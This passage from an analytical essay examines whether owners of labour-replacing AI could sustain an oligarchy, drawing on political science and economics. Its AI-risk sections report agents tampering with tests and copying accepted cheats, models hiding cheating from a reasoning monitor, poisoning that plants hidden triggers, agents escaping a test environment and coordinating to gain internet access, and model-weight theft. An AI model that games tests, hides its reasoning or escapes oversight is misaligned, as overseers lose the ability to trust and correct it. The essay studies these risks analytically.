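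In the model, oligarchy can also end peacefully. The less able oligarchs may eventually outnumber the able ones and decide they would be better off as citizens of a democracy, with good wages and a share of tax revenue. Labour-replacing AI would make democracy much less attractive to them by removing the wages.

### Could AI innovate for the oligarchs?

Acemoglu's result depends on owners having to run their own firms. He notes that if they could hand over management to more capable people at no cost, the barriers to newcomers "would create no distortions". An operator-aligned AI that could manage a firm and invent new products would be very close to a perfect hired manager, so a company could still do well after an incompetent heir inherited it.

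Such AI would also remove the oligarchs' original reason for blocking newcomers. In the model, they block entry to keep wages down, which would no longer matter if nobody worked for wages. They would still have a political reason, because a newcomer who became rich could become a rival.

The economic cost would probably be much smaller than Acemoglu's model implies, but it would not disappear. An owner would still have to accept the AI's advice, even when it recommends closing a business the family has run for 50 years. Owners would also have reasons to block one another's inventions. Someone whose power came from owning chip factories would lose a great deal if AI designed a system that needed a tenth as many chips. A newcomer who owned no chip factories could build that system in an open economy, but in an oligarchy the chip owner could ask the council to forbid it.

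### Too many would-be rulers

The biologist turned historian Peter Turchin thinks societies become unstable when they produce too many people who expect to be powerful. *Research Program* traces this to an oversupply of workers, which lowers living standards for most people and enriches those at the top, so more people try to join them. There are too few positions for them all, and some of the losers become a "counter-elite" that leads discontented people against the government.

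Turchin supports this with data on political violence. He finds peaks in the United States around 1870, 1920 and 1970, on top of a longer cycle, and similar patterns in ancient Rome and in early modern England, France and Russia. In 2010 he forecast another peak around 2020. The country had mass protests that year, followed by the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A Hoover Institution interviewer cited Turchin's evidence that the share of Americans with business and law degrees had been rising.

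One successful forecast, though impressive, is weak evidence for a cycle based on three earlier peaks. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* argues that the theory works only because Turchin keeps changing what "elite" means, sometimes counting people with high incomes and sometimes people in rare positions such as elected office. Political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the same objection in a review, and Compact's *End Times* calls the concepts vague and the method arbitrary.

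Persuasion adds that Turchin's own figures for four northern American states don't fit his account. Riots and similar events there peaked between about 1825 and 1835 and then fell, but his model would predict a rise in the 1850s and 1860s. American graduates also don't look like a frustrated class. Only about 5% of recent graduates are unemployed, and the median household headed by someone with a bachelor's degree earns $117,600, compared with $80,610 for all households.

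The same critic accepts a narrower, older version of the idea. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that unemployed graduates are especially dangerous to governments. In South Korea in 1960, law schools produced about 18 times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and most college graduates couldn't find work that matched their education.

Labour-replacing AI could put American lawyers, managers and officials in a similar position to those Korean graduates. They would know how institutions work and have the contacts to organise, and they would have lost their careers within a few years. If Huntington was right, the danger would be greatest while a techno-oligarchy was forming. A generation later, few people might still train for jobs that no longer existed, so there would be fewer disappointed candidates.

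### How fast the lead changes hands

A ruling group could also break up because its members' AI got better or worse. In late 2026 the lead in AI changes often. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). By 18 November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). On a separate index run by Epoch AI, Anthropic took the record from OpenAI in November, and OpenAI roughly matched it about a week later.

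A lead of a few weeks does not give an AI's owner enough time to subdue everyone else. But the same three companies keep exchanging first place, so the turnover is better evidence of rivalry within a small group than of how easily outsiders can join it. The rankings also leave out the models that companies keep for themselves, and a member of a ruling group would use the best model available, whether or not it was on sale. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

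Raschka calculates that outsiders with open-weight models are only about three months behind the leading public models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity, which matters more for seizing or defending power. If these gaps persisted, an owner who tried to rule through exclusive access to AI would have to succeed within months. However, the same lead would be a bigger advantage if AI progressed faster, and outsiders with a good model would still need chips to run it.

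If good models become common, owning one will no longer bring much profit or power. Suppose customers pay $100 for a service that needs a model, chips and electricity, each from a different owner. If four companies offer equally good models and only one sells suitable chips, competition will push down the price of the models, and the chip seller can take most of the $100. If chips later become plentiful and electricity runs short, the owners of power stations will gain instead, and after them perhaps the owners of land or rare minerals.

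Owning different businesses could divide a ruling group that agreed about everything else. Companies that sell to ordinary households would want those households to have money, while companies that sell to other AI companies wouldn't care. Three equal partners could become unequal within a few years, without anyone breaking an agreement, because a different input had become scarce. An oligarch who owned a little of everything would be the most secure, and a group of such people would have fewer reasons to quarrel.

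### A pact enforced by machines

Rivalry might not last if the owners used AI to police one another. Past oligarchs couldn't watch every barracks or read every account, so they had to guess what their partners were planning. AI could inspect every data centre, weapons factory and bank transfer, and report to all the owners at once. It would serve the same purpose as Myerson's council, but much more thoroughly. The owners would also be so rich that they might see little point in risking everything for more.

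Suppose nine owners each receive $100 billion a year, and one of them could seize the whole $900 billion by secretly building an army. An owner who is caught loses everything. If money is all that matters, cheating pays when its chance of success is above one in nine, so monitoring has to catch at least 89% of attempts. An owner who has little use for more than $100 billion would need much better odds to try it.

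Owners could also cheat for reasons other than greed. An owner who suspects that another is building an army may build one too, to be safe. Religious or political disagreements could make an owner unwilling to live under the others' decisions, however rich everyone was. And the pact has to hold every year. If each of the nine owners had an independent 1% chance a year of successfully breaking it, the pact would have an 8.6% chance of failing in any one year. To bring this below 0.1%, each owner's annual chance would have to be below about one in 9,000.

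The owners would need to agree on what to count. A limit on robots would be useless if one owner could hide a better model, and a limit on computing capacity would be useless if someone found a way to do the same work with a tenth of it. Each owner's inspectors would therefore have to examine the other owners' models and research, which would let them steal what they saw. The owners could instead have sealed AI systems do the inspecting and report only whether an owner had broken a rule, if everyone trusted those systems.

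That trust would be hard to establish. Whoever trained the inspector could give it a secret loyalty, and whoever updated it could change the rules. Each owner might insist on an inspector built by their own engineers, but the inspectors could then produce conflicting findings, and somebody would have to decide which was right.

The owners would also have to decide how many of them must agree before the machines punish anyone. In a group of nine, if five votes are enough, any five members can accuse the other four of cheating and divide their property. If all nine must agree, a cheat can veto the punishment. If seven must agree, three conspirators can block their own punishment, and seven members can still rob the other two. Punishing without a vote would avoid this problem, but a mistake by the inspector would then be disastrous for an innocent member.

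Some human ruling groups have kept such bargains for a long time. In the rebel regimes that Meng and Paine studied, leaders had to give commanders real control to win battles, so power was already divided when the rebels took power. Technology owners could copy this if each kept enough machines to resist the rest. They would have to maintain that balance through every change in technology because, by Boix and Svolik's argument, the members of any pact can't enforce it once they lose the ability to rebel.

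A breakthrough that doubled one owner's power would therefore threaten all the owners. They could require the inventor to share it, which would give each owner less reason to pay for research, or they could delay it until everyone was ready. Delay would bring back some of the stagnation that AI was supposed to end, and would be risky if a foreign rival did not wait. An owner who refused to share a large enough breakthrough might also become too strong for the others to punish.

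## Reliance on AI as a source of failure

A ruling group that handed administration and defence to AI would need to trust far fewer people, but it would have to trust the AI. The machines could mislead their owners, all make the same mistake, come under an enemy's control or stop serving the group. Human governments have similar problems, but they also have many employees who can notice a mistake and work around it. A techno-oligarchy would have dismissed most of those employees.

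### Bad news that rulers never hear

Powerful rulers often know little about their own countries. The economist Ronald Wintrobe explained why in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), calling the problem the dictator's dilemma. The more harshly a ruler can punish people, the more reason they have to praise the ruler and hide bad news. The ruler then can't tell how much of the praise is sincere.

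Small exaggerations add up as reports pass up to a ruler. Suppose a province harvests 100,000 tonnes of grain, and five levels of officials pass the figure up to the capital. If each adds 5% to stay out of trouble, the ruler hears about 128,000 tonnes. In 1958 Chinese officials reported a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real one was about 200 million. The government took grain from the villages based on inflated figures, which contributed to a famine that killed an estimated 15 to 45 million people.

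AI could bypass the officials by reading the original records, but the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in their 2022 essay *Spirals of Delusion* that it may make the problem worse. AI learns from data, and in a dictatorship fear and censorship have already distorted the data. The ruler may trust and act on the AI's conclusions because they seem objective. Democracies have elections and a free press to expose such mistakes, but a dictator has usually suppressed both.

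More data doesn't help if everyone lies in the same direction. If 10,000 villages each report their harvest with a random error of about 20%, the errors mostly cancel out and the average is off by about 0.2%. But if every village also adds 10% out of fear, the average is about 10% too high, however many villages report.

Censorship can have a similar effect on language software. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts showed this in 2021 by training software on two Chinese-language encyclopedias. The software trained on Baidu's encyclopedia, which follows government censorship rules, placed "democracy" closer to "chaos", while the version trained on Wikipedia placed it closer to "stability".

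The ruler's own actions can then reinforce the mistake. Suppose two towns are equally unhappy, but the police have made more arrests in one. An AI trained on arrest records would predict more unrest there and send more police. They would make more arrests, which would seem to confirm the prediction. The ruler might not learn that the other town was unhappy until it revolted.

### Flattery without fear

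AI can also learn to tell people what they want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that five AI assistants tended to flatter their users, for example by abandoning a correct answer when a user questioned it. This was partly because developers train AI to give answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too flattering. A ruling group that trained AI on its own approval could end up with AI that told it what it wanted to hear, as its officials had.

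A related problem is reward hacking, in which an AI gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in how people or software grade its work. If rulers rewarded an AI for reducing the number of protests, it might reclassify protests as traffic problems. Punishing the AI for this can lead it to hide the cheating rather than stop. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitor to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

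Even so, AI could report more honestly than frightened officials do, because it has no career or family to protect. A ruler could put the same question to many copies without hinting at the answer, and mix in questions with known answers. Sensors would also let the ruler check some facts without asking anyone. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' official growth figures with satellite images of their lights at night, and estimated that autocracies exaggerate yearly growth by about 35%.

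AI would therefore probably tell rulers much more about things that sensors can measure, such as harvests and troop movements, but help less with what people secretly think. A camera can count the protesters in a square, but not the people at home who would join if the crowd were slightly larger. Rulers could reward the AI for accurate predictions rather than pleasant ones, but revolts are rare, so they would have few chances to test its predictions of them.

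### Ten identical guards

Guards that run the same AI can all make the same mistake. Suppose an intruder has to get past ten robot guards, and each guard has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that lets the intruder through. The ruler's safety then depends almost entirely on how likely the guards are to fail together.

| How the ten guards fail | Chance that all fail on the same day | Average wait |
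|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 100 billion billion | Far longer than the age of the universe |
| A tenth of each guard's failures affect all ten | 1 in 1,000 | Nearly 3 years |
| Always together, because they are identical | 1 in 100 | Just over 3 months |

So ten identical guards are no safer than one against this kind of mistake. Having ten still helps against a flat battery or a broken leg, which would affect only one of them. In the middle row, adding another 90 guards would make almost no difference, because the shared failures would disable them too.

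If all the guards ran the same AI, an enemy who captured one could test thousands of tricks on it in private. An intruder can't practise on a copy of a human guard, and a trick that fools one human guard may not fool the next. Human guards do share some weaknesses, however, since they may all resent the same pay cut.

Updates can spread a fault even faster. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. A ruling group could limit the damage by updating its robots in stages, but the robots still waiting for an update would remain exposed to any weakness it was supposed to fix.

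Buying from several suppliers helps less than it seems to. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write software to the same specification. Each program was very reliable, but the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because some problems were hard for everyone. Language models have a similar weakness. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Many developers train on similar data with similar methods, so two brands of robot guard might be much less independent than they looked.

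### Cheating that spreads

AI systems that behave well alone can also go wrong together. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools to read files or run code, for example. The experiments used 20,111 agents running six commercial models, though about 80% of the agents ran the same OpenAI model.

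Each problem came with a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code just to pass them, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the faulty test. A cheating agent made that test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

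Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. A third of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

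Catching the cheat gave limited protection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. They may have copied the method because it was the only one they had seen pass the test. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

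Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and none of the work carried an "accepted" label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

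Warnings from honest agents prevented most cheating if they came early. When a team's record included one cheater whose work was unlabeled, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and two warnings to 2. But once the system accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

For a ruling group, the equivalent might be patrol robots that get credit whenever a door sensor detects them. If one robot found a way to trigger the sensor from across the yard and still got credit, the others might copy it and leave the door unguarded. Testing each robot on its own might not reveal this. Robots that learn from one another's work might also wait to see what the others were doing before choosing sides, as human soldiers do, which would remove one supposed advantage of using robots.

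These results don't show that AI agents would join a rebellion. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Copying is also not inevitable. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But an earlier study found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another. Rulers could also run hidden tests before accepting any work, as Vaid recommends.

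### Theft, tampering and sabotage

A thief can copy a trained model and leave the original running. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the owners limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying the model would take about three months, which would give them much more time to notice. But an engineer might still carry the file out on a drive.

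*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a model, ranging from bribery to attacks on the hardware. It concludes that no AI company could yet reliably keep out the most capable governments. A theft would end the owners' exclusive access to the model, though their machines would keep working. The thief could also use the stolen copy to search for tricks that worked on every guard running the same model.

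An enemy could instead tamper with the AI during training. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model. The number stayed about the same across model sizes, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is far simpler than a secret loyalty. But it would be very useful to an attacker if a defence system produced gibberish during an attack.

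Sabotage can include false reports that hide the damage. The Stuxnet worm, widely believed to be the work of the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant around 2010. It changed the speed of the machines while showing operators normal readings. A ruling group that relied only on AI for information about its country could miss a similar attack for months, unless someone inspected the machines in person.

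Attackers can also disable AI by cutting off its electricity. A large AI data centre can use a gigawatt, as much as a large city, and its power arrives through transformers that are hard to hide and can take years to replace. In April 2013 gunmen who were never caught fired at a substation near San Jose in California and knocked out 17 transformers. Engineers avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but the repairs took almost a month.

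A cut in the chip supply would weaken a ruling group more slowly. If 10% of its remaining chips wore out each year and it couldn't replace them, it would have 59% of its original chips after five years and 35% after ten. It would have time to make a deal or build a factory, although a chip factory needs equipment that very few companies can make. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

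The owners could protect themselves by spreading out their data centres and giving each robot its own computer. Running a finished model takes much less computing capacity than training one, so a robot security force might keep working even after the biggest data centres lost power. But an enemy who captured a robot might obtain the model stored in it, and the owners might be unable to correct or recall robots they had lost contact with.

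### AI that stops serving its owners

An AI could also work well but pursue aims its owners never intended. Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding good behaviour in training, and hope the model will keep behaving well in situations the training didn't cover. A model that had learned to seek high scores or more computing capacity might act loyally as long as that served those aims.

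In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. In July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe groups of agents coordinating that summer to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. The three campaign against developing superhuman AI, so they are inclined to see the incident as a sign of worse to come. Cheating on a test is very different from overthrowing a government, but the agents did cooperate in ways their owner had not authorised.

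AI companies now publish assessments of this danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also argues that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely. But it accepts that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and that their behaviour could change suddenly as they get larger. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

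METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

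The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, today's low risk is weak evidence about the risk to a techno-oligarchy. Its rulers would need AI able to run an army and an economy, so they couldn't rely on the AI being too limited to do serious harm.

### Safe from people but not from the AI

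The owners could become more vulnerable to their AI by protecting themselves from other people. To prevent a coup, they would want as few people as possible to be able to stop the AI, and would want it to ignore anyone else who tried. They might also close newspapers and dismiss judges. If the AI then began to act against the owners, few people would be able to notice, and even fewer could stop it.

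Rulers would also lose their usual means of discipline. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues that even the strictest authoritarian governments cannot hold autonomous AI to account, partly because the threat of punishment doesn't influence it. Veitch probably overstates how helpless governments are, since they can retrain an AI or switch it off without proving that it broke a law. But an official thinking of joining a plot may be afraid of prison, and an AI might have no equivalent fear, which could make it more honest than officials but also harder to deter.

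AI can still make an order last longer if it removes more risk than it adds. Suppose a ruling group with human staff has a 4% chance of falling each year, which gives it a 13% chance of lasting 50 years. Automation reduces the yearly risk from people to 0.5%. If the AI adds another 0.5%, the group's chance of lasting 50 years rises to 61%. If the AI adds 3%, the chance rises only to 17%.

Nobody can yet measure the AI's part of that risk. It might fall as the owners learned how their machines behaved, but it could rise again whenever they replaced a familiar model with a more capable one. A coup might also leave the oligarchy in place under new rulers, while an AI takeover might leave no human ruling group at all.

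### Forgetting how to manage without it

An AI failure would be less dangerous if people could take over the work, but they may have forgotten how. Carvalho argues that using AI could make people less capable, which would encourage employers to use still more AI. He describes four ways this could happen.

- Students stop learning skills in which they can't compete. If a program improves from beating half of human coders to beating 85% of them, fewer students will learn to code, so the same program may beat 95% of the next generation without getting any better.
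- Practice at one task often improves performance at others. A researcher who never does routine mathematics may be worse at having new ideas or checking someone else's.
- People learn from classmates and colleagues, so even those who want to learn will do worse if the people around them have stopped trying.
- Children whose parents and neighbours have no work have fewer examples of habits such as punctuality and persistence.

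Carvalho points to the decline of literacy in Europe after the fall of the Western Roman Empire, and to indigenous societies that lost skills under colonial rule. Both comparisons are imperfect, because war or conquest had also destroyed the institutions that taught people.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues provides more direct evidence. It followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the clinics introduced AI. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop, but it came within months of AI's introduction.

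Organisations may not notice that they have lost skills until something goes wrong. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that managers see AI producing plausible work and conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work. They stop hiring beginners, so nobody learns from the experienced staff, who eventually leave. The organisation keeps producing as much as before but can no longer recover from an unusual failure. This is a theory based mainly on research about software, and Rohde has not measured how common the problem is.

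The loss of human skills could take decades to become serious. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who can run its power grid by hand, spread evenly in age from 25 to 65. If it stops training new ones, it will still have 500 after 20 years. After 30 years it will have 250, all of them over 55, and after 40 years none. A ruling group might therefore survive a major AI failure in its first decade but not in its fourth.

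People sometimes keep practising a skill after machines surpass them. Chess is more popular than it was before computers beat the world champion in 1997, and human Go players started making better moves after AI beat their champions in 2016. AI can be an excellent teacher, so a population with plenty of free time could become more skilled. But chess players have fans and tournaments to motivate them. Few people are likely to practise restarting a power grid for fun, so the owners would have to pay some people to do it.

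### Safeguards that need people

A careful ruling group could reduce all these dangers by using several kinds of AI, testing them constantly and keeping enough skilled staff to run essential services. But each safeguard requires people whom the rulers would have to trust.

To be 95% confident that a machine makes a dangerous mistake less than once in a million decisions, the owners would need about three million realistic tests without one. AI could run most of them, but people would still have to decide what counted as dangerous and check that the testing AI was honest, and they would learn exactly how to defeat the machines. Using several kinds of AI would similarly require several teams of developers, any of which might use its position as a supplier to try to gain power.

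The owners would also have to decide who could switch the machines off. Suppose they choose three people, each with a 50% chance of noticing a serious AI failure in time and acting on it. If the three act independently, there is a 12.5% chance that none of them stops it. With 50 people the chance is practically zero. But if each of the 50 also has a 0.1% chance a year of using the switch to help a coup, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is nearly 5%, compared with 0.3% for three people.

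Even 50 people might not help if they all relied on the same AI for information. An AI that hid a failure from one of them could probably hide it from the rest. Some of them would need their own instruments, or would have to visit the power stations and barracks themselves. They would then know things about the country that the rulers did not.

The owners' most difficult choice would be whether to retain staff who could keep the electricity, water and food supply going without AI. These people could also do it without the owners, and they could strike or support a rival. The owners could divide them into small groups and pay them well, but these are old methods of preventing coups and their weaknesses remain. The owners might accept the risk because they would still need far fewer people than a human government does.

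The owners might eventually stop wanting to keep thousands of backup staff who know how to turn the AI off. In every year without a serious failure, the staff would look expensive and slightly threatening, and an owner who proposed dismissing some of them could promise the other owners both savings and safety. It would be hard to argue for keeping the staff if the AI had worked well for 20 years.

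## Foreign rivals and war

If the owners of advanced AI feared a foreign attack, they might keep people who could run the country without AI. They might also automate faster, so that no rival could overtake them. Foreign pressure has led some earlier rulers to share power and given others an excuse not to.

### How outsiders bring regimes down

Conquest is the most direct way to end a regime, but it has become rare. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts 207 states that existed between 1816 and 2000, of which 50 ended violently, the great majority before 1945. In Svolik's data on dictators since 1946, foreign intervention accounts for only 16 of 303 irregular exits. If the same proportion applied to a regime with a 5% yearly risk of collapse, foreign intervention would account for only about 0.26 percentage points of that risk. But if AI removed every other cause of collapse, the regime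 would still have a 23% chance of falling within a century.

Governments impose sanctions far more often than they invade. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of cases since the First World War. Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition of their work and accepted only five. Rulers can usually shift the hardship onto the population, and a techno-oligarchy that no longer needed workers could do this more easily than most. The effects of a chip ban would be harder to shift, because without new chips the machines that kept the rulers in power would gradually deteriorate.

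Foreign governments also help a regime's opponents. Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 covert attempts by the United States to change foreign governments during the Cold War, 25 of which put its preferred side in power. Foreign agents would find few officers to bribe in a techno-oligarchy, but a single engineer or discontented owner might be more useful to them than a regiment.

A better life abroad can weaken a regime without anyone intending it. Roughly three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, tens of thousands more escaped by that route, which encouraged the protests in East Germany. But seeing a richer country does not always make people rebel. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that East Germans who could receive West German television were more satisfied with their government than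 those who couldn't, probably because the broadcasts entertained them.

### Mass armies and political rights

Foreign danger may also give ordinary people power, because rulers need soldiers. Aristotle observed that places suited to cavalry tended to become oligarchies, because only the rich could keep horses, while navies and light infantry gave the poor more influence. In 1954 the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed a general rule that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population serves in the armed forces. Rulers have to make people willing to fight, and refusing the demands of people with weapons and training is dangerous.

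Britain in the First World War seems to be a case of rulers sharing power with the people who fought for them. About 40% of British men could not vote in 1914. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and most women over 30, partly because few politicians wanted to tell returning soldiers that they had no say.

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) used figures on the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 to investigate why huge armies appeared and then shrank. Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it marched through, so one of several million would soon have starved. Railways could supply an army of that size and the telegraph could direct it, which allowed states to mobilise 10% of their population. Later, missiles and satellites let armed forces hit distant targets precisely with far fewer people.

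To test this, Onorato and his co-authors looked for changes in army size after 1859, when an army first made major use of railways in combat, and after 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical. Armies grew after 1859 and shrank after 1970. The researchers found no clear increase after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. Countries with longer railway networks mobilised more people, and those with cruise missiles mobilised fewer.

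Governments that wanted big armies might have built more railways, which would make railways' effect on army size look larger than it was. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting war tended to take over railways rather than build more. They have no similar evidence about cruise missiles, so their explanation for the growth of armies is stronger than their explanation for the decline.

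Their tests explain the size of armies, not who could vote. Scheve and Stasavage's other research connects mass war with higher taxes on the rich, since people whose sons were conscripted demanded that the wealthy sacrifice something too. Mass war is less closely connected with the right to vote. Most white American men could vote before the Civil War, when the country had a tiny army. Stalin's Soviet Union mobilised more than 30 million people against Germany without offering them a free election. A ruler's need for soldiers therefore gives people bargaining power, but a strong enough police force may let the ruler refuse to bargain.

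### When wars need few soldiers

Dozens of countries became democracies in the three decades after 1970, even as mass armies declined, which suggests that mass armies were not the main support of democracy. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and nobody lost the vote. One likely reason is that governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers. Labour-replacing AI would remove that need as well, including the need for workers in weapons factories.

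Drones have not yet replaced large armies. Russia and Ukraine both use drones on an enormous scale, but they have still kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers at the front.

Whether a foreign threat leads rulers to make concessions depends on how much it would cost to fight with machines instead of people. Suppose human brigades cost $1 billion each, plus $20 billion in concessions to make people willing to fight, while machine brigades cost $3 billion each and require no concessions. Against a small threat that requires five brigades, people would cost $25 billion and machines $15 billion. Against a large threat that requires 40, people would cost $60 billion and machines $120 billion, so the rulers would do better to make the concessions. If the price of a machine brigade then fell to $1 billion, machines would be cheaper however large the threat, and the rulers could respond to a dangerous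 enemy by building more of them without conceding anything to the population.

### Three possible worlds

A single techno-oligarchy among democracies would face several kinds of foreign pressure. Its people could see that others lived differently, its opponents could flee abroad, and its neighbours could refuse to sell it chips. While it still needed human soldiers and engineers, rivalry with other countries would give its rulers a reason to share power, if only to stop the best people from leaving. Once it no longer needed them, rivalry would mainly push its rulers to automate.

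But the democracies might not apply much pressure. They have often supported useful autocracies, such as Saudi Arabia, and they would find it very hard to isolate a country that supplied their AI. They might also fall behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that authoritarian countries could build up automated industry faster by consuming less or ignoring environmental rules. In one of their illustrations, a set of automated factories can copy itself in two years, and three quarters of the factories are always used for this. Industry then grows by 75% every two years, or about 16-fold in a decade. If voters in a democracy insisted on using half the factories to make consumer goods, its industry would grow less than eightfold in that time.

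The pressure to automate would be strongest in a world of several competing techno-oligarchies. A ruler who slowed down to test the machines properly, or to keep people in important jobs, would risk defeat by one who did not. People would have no free country to compare with their own. The rulers might protect one another from revolt, as Europe's monarchs did after 1815, when Austria put down a revolution in Naples and France put down one in Spain. But they would have good reasons to encourage plots against each other, and any of them might start a war.

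Rule by oligarchs could persist even if individual oligarchies were fragile. If five oligarchies each had a 2% chance of collapsing per year, each would have a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. The chance that at least one lasted that long would be about 90%, assuming their collapses were independent. A war between oligarchies might also just replace one set of oligarchs with another.

If one techno-oligarchy dominated the world, no foreign enemies would press it to share power or to hurry, so it could automate cautiously. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that a world government would be unusually durable because it would have no such enemies, though it could still split or fail from within.

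### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might reach that position without fighting. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI that can do scientific research would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Robots could then build factories that build more robots. They estimate that a $100,000 robot replacing a worker paid $50,000 a year could pay for itself in under six months, because it could work around the clock.

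Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines what would happen if this made growth speed up as an economy got larger. At present, two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, an economy that starts with output *Y*₀ reaches, after *t* years,

*Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and *k* is 0.001, so they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year. The larger country's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 69% after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16. The formula soon gives an infinite output, so real growth would have to slow down at some point, but by then the smaller country might no longer matter.

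Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would pull ahead. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. Forethought thinks this is possible, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade suddenly might reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A dominant country could instead reduce its trade gradually.

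Copying is a bigger obstacle. Poorer countries have often grown faster than rich ones by adopting technology that others invented. American AI companies would also want to sell to German factories, which already have the machines and workers, so many of the new robots would be made in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales.

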